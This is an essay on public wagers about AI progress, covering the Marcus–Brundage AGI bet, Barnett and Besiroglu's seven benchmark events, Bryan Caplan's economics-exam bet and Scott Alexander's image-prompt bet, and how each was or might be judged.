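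The word "scientific" is the weakest point in his case, because the list has a separate mathematics task and a judge might reserve the word for discoveries about the natural world. The nearest evidence from physics falls short of discovery. *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (Tabarrok, 2026) describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 98% of 50 unpublished research-level problems, at under $3 each. But people had set those problems and already knew the answers, and a world expert could typically have solved one in about a day.

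A judge might also ask what the results are good for. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that he knew of no direct practical implications of the results in OpenAI's October release. But he had no doubt that mathematicians who understood the papers' "clever new ideas" could use them, in some cases for practical purposes.

Marcus has not said how he would score these results under the bet, but his comments suggest how he might argue. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) complained that OpenAI had not disclosed its procedure or its failure rate. He wrote that the new system could be "a legitimate step toward AGI" or could have "no generality whatsoever".

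In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, with the help of Claude. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called this "truly, genuinely amazing" but objected that Alpöge had guided the work for months. That guidance would probably disqualify the proof under the bet's limit on human involvement. The objection applies much less to Anthropic's algorithm.

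Marcus also pointed out that the Riemann proof depended on Lean, a program that checks proofs, and on a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics. Other fields have nothing similar, and he compared the result to Deep Blue's chess victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997, which didn't generalise to much else. This is a serious argument against calling the system AGI, but the discovery task doesn't require the same method to work in biology or business. The bet tests generality mainly by requiring eight different tasks. But the judges may also rule on how general a successful system is, so Marcus could still raise the point.

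In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) objects to a "neverending shell game" in which sceptics dismiss each new achievement and name another that would really change their minds. A bet's written terms ought to prevent this, but "paradigm-shifting" is vague enough to allow some of it.

Litt did the opposite in a separate bet. In March 2025 he gave the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu three-to-one odds that by 2030 AI would not be writing number theory papers on its own at the level of the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals. According to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, he conceded in August 2026, before any such paper existed, because he expected one very soon. He still thought the models' best work covered only "a fairly small sliver of what mathematicians do".

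### What Brundage still needs

If the panel accepted the discovery, Brundage would then need seven of the other nine tasks, and his chance in the earlier illustration would rise from 52% to about 83%.

The book and screenplay tasks may not help Brundage, and Marcus still thinks AI can't write Pulitzer-worthy novels. One reader of the announcement proposed mixing AI texts with prize-winning ones and asking judges to pick out the AI texts. That would at least prevent prejudice against an AI author, but the reader would have let the AI pass if a single text fooled the judges. Without the books and screenplays, Brundage would need every remaining task, including video games.

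The evidence on games is discouraging for Brundage. Epoch AI had models play a complex board game, Earthborne Rangers, repeatedly to see whether they improved, and in July 2026 it reported "little evidence" that they learned from experience. The test used a board game rather than a video game, and newer models have come out since, but picking up an unfamiliar game within a few hours depends on the same kind of learning.

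Brundage does not appear to have updated his forecast publicly in 2026, and Marcus has predicted that AGI will not arrive in 2026 or 2027. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. At those odds, Brundage had an expected loss of about $16,000. That forecast is nearly two years old and predates all the mathematical results, so it is a poor guide to Brundage's chances today.

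As of June 2026, the announcement named no judges. The panel may take months to decide, so the result may not come until well into 2028.

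## Three bets decided by benchmarks, exam papers and image prompts

Marcus and Brundage gave their panel broad discretion over ten loosely worded tasks. Three earlier bets tried to leave less to a judge. One used mostly numerical thresholds, another used a professor's exams, and the third used a fixed list of image prompts.

### Barnett and Besiroglu's seven events

In April 2022, a post on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, put the chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years at more than 30%. Matthew Barnett thought this was strongly overstated. So did Tamay Besiroglu, who three years later took the optimistic side of Litt's bet on number theory papers. Barnett and Besiroglu (2022), in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, offered to bet up to $1,000 that no more than one of seven events would happen by 1 January 2026:

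1. AI scores above 80% in every subject of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects;
2. a company carries out a single training run that uses more than 10^30 operations or would cost $1 billion at cloud-computing prices;
3. AI scores above 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without using a calculator;
4. AI solves more than 80% of the competition-level problems in APPS, a coding benchmark, with one attempt at each;
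5. AI wins gold in the IMO Grand Challenge, which is based on the International Mathematical Olympiad for school students;
6. a robot loads and unloads an ordinary dishwasher with an error rate below 1%, taking less than 120% of the average human time;
7. Tesla's self-driving software makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

They offered even odds on that deadline, and three to one in their own favour on the same events happening by 2030. Two people accepted. Tomás B. took the 2026 bet at $500 a side. Nathan Helm-Burger took the 2030 bet, risking $1,500 to win $500, so he needed a 75% chance of winning to break even.

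Several readers complained that the bet didn't contradict the post, because someone who sees a 30% chance of danger has no obvious reason to accept a bet that needs a 50% or 75% chance to break even. Barnett replied that the seven events fell well short of AGI, so anyone worried about AGI should think them much more likely than AGI. Another reader pointed out that Helm-Burger's side paid 33% over eight years, less than one might expect from an index fund, and that if it won, the winner might have little use for money.

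The "no more than one" rule favored the takers, though. If each event had an independent 25% chance, Barnett and Besiroglu would have won only about 44% of the time. They would have won more often if the events tended to happen together.

The bet soon turned against them. In mid-2022 Google's Minerva model scored about 50% on MATH, up from a previous best of 6.9%. Barnett cut his estimated chance of winning to 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030, which happened to be his exact break-even points. He conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, and Besiroglu conceded that December. Both men paid, though one of the winners took the money on condition that he could give it back if progress turned out slower than expected.

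### Which of the seven happened

Because of the early concessions, nobody had to judge the events against the terms. At least two of the events appear to have happened before the deadline, which would have been enough to decide both versions of the bet.

Models from Google and OpenAI passed 90% on MATH in 2024. A strict judge could still have objected, because the bet's terms exclude results from models trained on the test problems, and researchers have since found signs of such contamination in MATH.

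The Olympiad result is less open to doubt because the problems were new. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental model had solved five of that year's six problems, scoring 35 points out of 42, the cut-off for a gold medal. Olympiad graders marked Google's answers, and former medallists marked OpenAI's.

The 2025 results should count as gold "for the IMO Grand Challenge" under the rules Barnett and Besiroglu set. The original challenge asked for formal proofs that a computer could check, and both models wrote theirs in ordinary language. But Barnett and Besiroglu had replaced the challenge's rules with criteria from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. They added that the model did not have to be open-source, as long as it clearly showed the ability to win gold at the Olympiad.

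The MMLU and APPS conditions are harder to judge. GPT-4 averaged 86.4% on MMLU in 2023, but the terms required every subject to pass, and an average that high can include several subjects below 80%. Judging the training-run condition depends on outside estimates of cost, since companies seldom publish what they spend. The dishwashing robot and Tesla conditions remained unmet. The latter required Tesla itself to publish an error rate that included mistakes a human driver had prevented.

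### What the benchmarks measured

In a retrospective posted under the offer, Barnett called the bet "really bad in hindsight" and went through his mistakes event by event. He had relied on other people's descriptions of MATH as a very hard test. When he later downloaded it, he judged that about 80% of the problems were routine, and some were simple enough for an ordinary algebra program. The 6.9% record had come from a version of GPT-2, already an old model, so the jump to 50% partly reflected how little anyone had tried before.

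Barnett found similar weaknesses elsewhere. A program could pass every test case in APPS and still be wrong. Guessing gets 25% on MMLU, so he thought 80% wouldn't show much competence. A reader objected that experts score about 90% and ordinary people about 35%. He had chosen 100,000 miles as something like human-level driving, then realised that most drivers cover far more than that in a lifetime. He still thought he had been right about only one of the seven, the dishwashing robot.

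The bettors had picked these tasks because they seemed trivial for an AGI and very easy for a system a few steps short of one. If they were right, failure on all of the tasks would have been good evidence that AGI was far off, but success is much weaker evidence that AGI is near, because a system could pass a test of routine algebra long before it could do most intellectual work. Barnett made this point from the start, when he wrote of a "huge gap" between good benchmark scores and large economic effects.

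Failing the physical tasks may also be poor evidence that an AI is not dangerous. The LessWrong poster, who had by then retracted the original post, argued that an AI could become dangerous through software engineering alone, without being able to drive or handle dishes. Events so far fit that argument better than the view behind the bet.

Losing changed Barnett's mind, but less than one might expect. He moved his median date for AI that scores very highly on college exams from about 2030 to 2025. For AI that radically transforms human life, he moved it from about 2070 to 2047, citing possible delays from regulation and war. A reader argued that he should move much further because he had lost a bet designed to test whether dangerous AI could arrive by 2029. Barnett had the stronger argument, because the thresholds he lost on were weak evidence about the transformation he was forecasting,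 though that is also a good reason to think they were the wrong thresholds to bet on.

### Bryan Caplan's economics exams

Barnett had already taken the optimistic side of another bet by the time he conceded, this one with Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University. Caplan keeps a public list of his wagers and had gone nearly two decades without losing one. ChatGPT had just earned a D on his autumn 2022 midterm in labour economics. In *AI Bet!*, Caplan (2023) argued that at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver, and that enthusiasm for AI looked like "mass hysteria".

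Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choice by 30 January 2029. The AI gets one attempt at each, and Caplan marks its answers as if a student had written them. Barnett wins if the AI gets an A on at least five of the six, with an A- counting as an A. The stake is $500 a side, and Barnett paid his in advance.

If Barnett thinks an exam was flawed or the marking unfair, he can appeal to the economist Alex Tabarrok or to another economist both men accept. Tabarrok can only replace the exam with the next most recent one, not change a grade. If he excludes more than four exams, the bet is cancelled and Barnett gets his money back.

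These terms have at least two gaps. Caplan "owes" $500 if he loses, but the terms don't specify whether he must also return the prepaid $500. If he didn't, Barnett could at best break even, so presumably Barnett gets both. Caplan will also write some of the exams after seeing what AI is bad at, so he could in principle target its weaknesses. However, his students have to take the same exams, which limits how strange he can make them.

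GPT-4 came out two months after the bet began. Caplan (2023), in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, gave it 73 out of 100 on the exam that ChatGPT had nearly failed. An A required 60, and 73 would have been the fourth-highest score in the class. Barnett (2023), in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, graded GPT-4 on the same exam himself, trying to be as picky as Caplan, and also gave it an A.

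Caplan wondered whether the model had been lucky or had seen his blog post about the exam in training, so he gave it a new midterm. *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* reports a score of 74, where 50 was enough for the top grade.

A student can make bad mistakes and still get an A on Caplan's scale. GPT-4 got full marks on two questions about what particular economists had argued. But it got 3 out of 10 on a question about whether licensing car mechanics would raise their wages, and Caplan said it had failed to apply basic supply and demand. His first exam result has some of the same weakness as Barnett's benchmarks, since a student can reach 60 points with a good memory and uneven reasoning.

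### Caplan's explanation and his odds

Caplan wrote, "Base rates have clearly failed me." He had expected the AI to get a C in 2023, a B three years later and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. That last forecast made the bet look safe to him. If each exam had a one-half chance of an A, the AI would get five or more As out of six only about 11% of the time (7 in 64).

A reader of the original announcement had already objected that his method, applying a 95% base rate to every new technology, would be right about most of them but miss every one that matters. The base rate was also a poor fit for the bet, because a technology can disappoint its investors, as most do, and still pass an undergraduate exam.

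Caplan did not concede. After the first A, he put his chance of winning "via luck" at 10–15%, about what it would be if the AI had a 90% chance of an A on each exam. He could wait without losing money, because Barnett had already paid him and inflation was reducing the real value of anything he might owe.

Caplan marks the exams that decide his own bet. He gave GPT-4 the grade that hurt his side, even with money and a long winning streak at stake. He also published the questions, his model answers, GPT-4's answers and his reasons for each deduction. He considered taking off two more marks, then noticed that the question hadn't asked for what was missing. This is good evidence that he will mark the real exams fairly. If he later gives the deciding B, that ruling will be in his own favour, and readers will need the published answers more than his reputation to judge whether it is fair.

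### Scott Alexander's image prompts

The third bet grew out of attempts to generate a stained-glass design in 2022 with DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator. The model could draw a woman, a raven and a key, but often mixed up which belonged where. This is a failure of compositionality, the ability to combine parts as a description specifies. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, expected slightly better models to fix it within months. A reader called Vitor thought the failure showed the lack of an "internal world model" and that fixing it might require solving AI as a whole.

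Alexander (2022) based his case in *My Bet* on how newer models handled prompts that earlier ones had failed. He ran nine prompts that Marcus had used to show the limits of GPT-2 through a newer model, which got between five and seven right. He did the same with six prompts that an early GPT-3 had failed, and scored the newer version at four and a half. He allowed that Marcus could still be right that the models lacked some deeper ability, but said none of the examples had captured it.

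The terms, which Alexander (2025), in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, sets out in full, used prompts for five pictures:

1. a library scene in stained glass, in which a woman has a raven on her shoulder and the raven holds a key in its mouth;
2. an oil painting set in a factory, where a man looks at a cat in a top hat;
3. digital art of a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail;
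4. a 3D render of a fox with lipstick on, held by an astronaut in space;
5. pixel art of a farmer who is inside a cathedral and holds a red basketball.

On 1 June 2025, the best available model would produce ten images for each prompt. Alexander would win $100 if at least three prompts each had at least one image that was correct "in every particular". If the two men disagreed, the essayist Gwern would decide.

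The terms set a strict standard for each picture, but they require very little reliability because they allow ten attempts per prompt. A model that gets each image right only one time in ten has a 65% chance of at least one success on a given prompt, and about a 77% chance of passing at least three of the five.

### Who decides whether it is a bell?

Alexander declared victory after three months in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, judging that Google's Imagen had succeeded on the cat, llama and basketball prompts. Imagen would not generate images of people, so he had replaced them with robots. He accepted one robot as a farmer partly because it wore a small hat.

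Readers protested, and the data-labelling company Surge AI (2022) asked ten of its raters to judge the pictures. Nine accepted the best cat picture. They split five to five on the llama, because some thought the object near its tail was a globe rather than a bell. None saw a farmer, and most of the basketballs looked orange. By the raters' count, Imagen had passed one prompt, not three, and Alexander withdrew his claim.

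Surge's raters also found an ambiguity that nobody had noticed when the bet was made. In the prompt "a man in a factory looking at a cat wearing a top hat", either the man or the cat could be wearing the hat.

In January 2024 Surge's founder, Edwin Chen, tested newer models and gave the best of them, DALL-E 3, two out of five. It put lipstick on a fox, but the astronaut in the picture wasn't quite holding the animal. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) showed a 90% forecast that a model would win, in Chen's judgment, by the end of 2023. The forecasters may have judged the progress of image models well but misjudged how strict Chen would be.

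In late 2024, *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with imagen 3* gave Google's Imagen 3 four out of five. Alexander gave what appear to be the same images three, because the fox still had no lipstick. Either score would have won him the bet, but he had no independent grader, so he let the bet continue.

On 1 June 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o got all five prompts right on the first try. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, and was "willing to call the ball 'red'" because the whole picture had a yellow tint. That judgement didn't affect the result, because the model could have failed the basketball prompt and one other and still passed. The disputes of 2022 decided the outcome only because Imagen was close to the passing threshold.

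Vitor conceded but objected to Alexander's conduct. Alexander had written that they agreed to let robots stand in for humans. In *Open Thread 390*, Alexander apologised and admitted that he had slightly changed the terms, and had claimed victory, retracted the claim and claimed it again, all without consulting Vitor.

### Did the winner prove his point?

In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus (2025) accepted that Alexander had won the bet but denied that AI had mastered compositionality. The prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained on them. When Marcus asked GPT-4o for a line of five odd characters, including a five-legged dog and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels, it failed four times in a row.

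Marcus's suspicion about training data is the weaker of his two points. Alexander replied that GPT-4o also succeeded on new prompts of similar difficulty, and Marcus himself had found one, for a scientist in a nightclub with a red basketball resting on a blue frisbee. The five characters are better evidence. Alexander had reported a similar failure in his own victory post, where GPT-4o could not quite draw a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper and a raven holding a key. He compared this to a person trying to remember a long sentence after hearing it once. On that view, the model has the ability but runs out of capacity, while Marcus thinks it lacks the ability, and five prompts of moderate length can't show which explanation is right.

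Marcus offered Alexander a new bet, predicting that clear failures of this kind would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. He named no prompts, so developers could not prepare for them. But the two men would need someone to decide how much searching is allowed before a failure no longer counts as "easy to find".
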